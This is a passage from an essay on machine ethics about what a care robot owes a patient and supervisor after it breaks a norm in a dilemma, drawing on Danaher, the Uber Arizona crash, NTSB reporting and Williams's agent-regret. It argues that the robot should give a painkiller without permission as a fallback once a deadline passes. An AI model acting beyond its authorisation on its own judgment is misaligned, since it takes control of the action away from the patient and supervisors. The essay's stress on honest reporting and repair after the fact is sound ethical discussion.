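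A machine also follows instructions that people wrote. If a hospital programs its robots to choose at random between equally urgent patients, its managers are responsible for that policy, even though none of them chose which patient had to wait. Danaher's argument is most persuasive when people have discussed and accepted such a policy in advance. Nobody then has to choose between patients at the bedside, but people can still object to the policy and change it.

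### What is left when every move fails

Sometimes the robot finds no other option, nobody answers and the deadline arrives. The robot should then carry out its fallback, since further delay will usually make things worse. If the fallback is to give the painkiller without permission, the robot still has obligations to the patient and the supervisor afterwards.

The robot first owes them a report stating which norm it broke, what alternatives it considered, whom it called and when, and what it expected to happen. The report should say that the robot found no way to avoid breaking a norm, without claiming that none existed. The patient should also get an explanation, since he took the drug.

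People are more likely to report honestly if they don't expect the report to be used against them. US law prevents an NTSB report from being used as evidence in a civil claim for damages arising from the accident. But somebody must also be accountable for the outcome. Cummings cites a flight-simulator study from 2000 in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors from relying too much on automation. An organisation can have both honest reports and accountability by having one team investigate what happened and another decide on compensation or discipline.

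The next duty is repair. The robot should watch the patient for side effects and call for help if they appear. If the drug harms him, the care home should pay for his treatment. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019).

Repair also means removing the cause of the conflict. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on and had changed its own radars to a different frequency to prevent interference. The software allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk and kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. It could also brake in an emergency to make a crash less severe, even if it couldn't prevent the crash. A new camera system alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. Uber made these changes within nine months of the crash, so it could probably have made at least some of them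 beforehand.

Some philosophers think people should feel regret even for harm they could not avoid causing. In a 1976 paper, Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to comfort him, but they would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Rosalind Hursthouse argues that even a virtuous person who makes the best choice in a dilemma may still have something to regret or make up for. Lisa Tessman goes further and holds that some moral requirements bind us even when we cannot meet them, so people can fail morally without having had a better option.

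Hicks, who draws on all three, worries that robots will not feel regret and that the public finds their indifference disturbing. As Foot warned, feeling guilty does not prove guilt, but regret leads people to acknowledge the person they harmed, offer to make amends and try to prevent the same thing from happening again.

A robot can do some of this without feeling anything. It can report the harm, offer help and keep the case open until someone has changed the rule, the phone line or the list of actions that led to it. But if it says "I deeply regret this", it may mislead the patient and make it easier for the people responsible to stay away. Someone from the care home should visit him, explain what happened and apologise for leaving the robot without instructions. The best person is probably the supervisor or manager who could have arranged permission the evening before.
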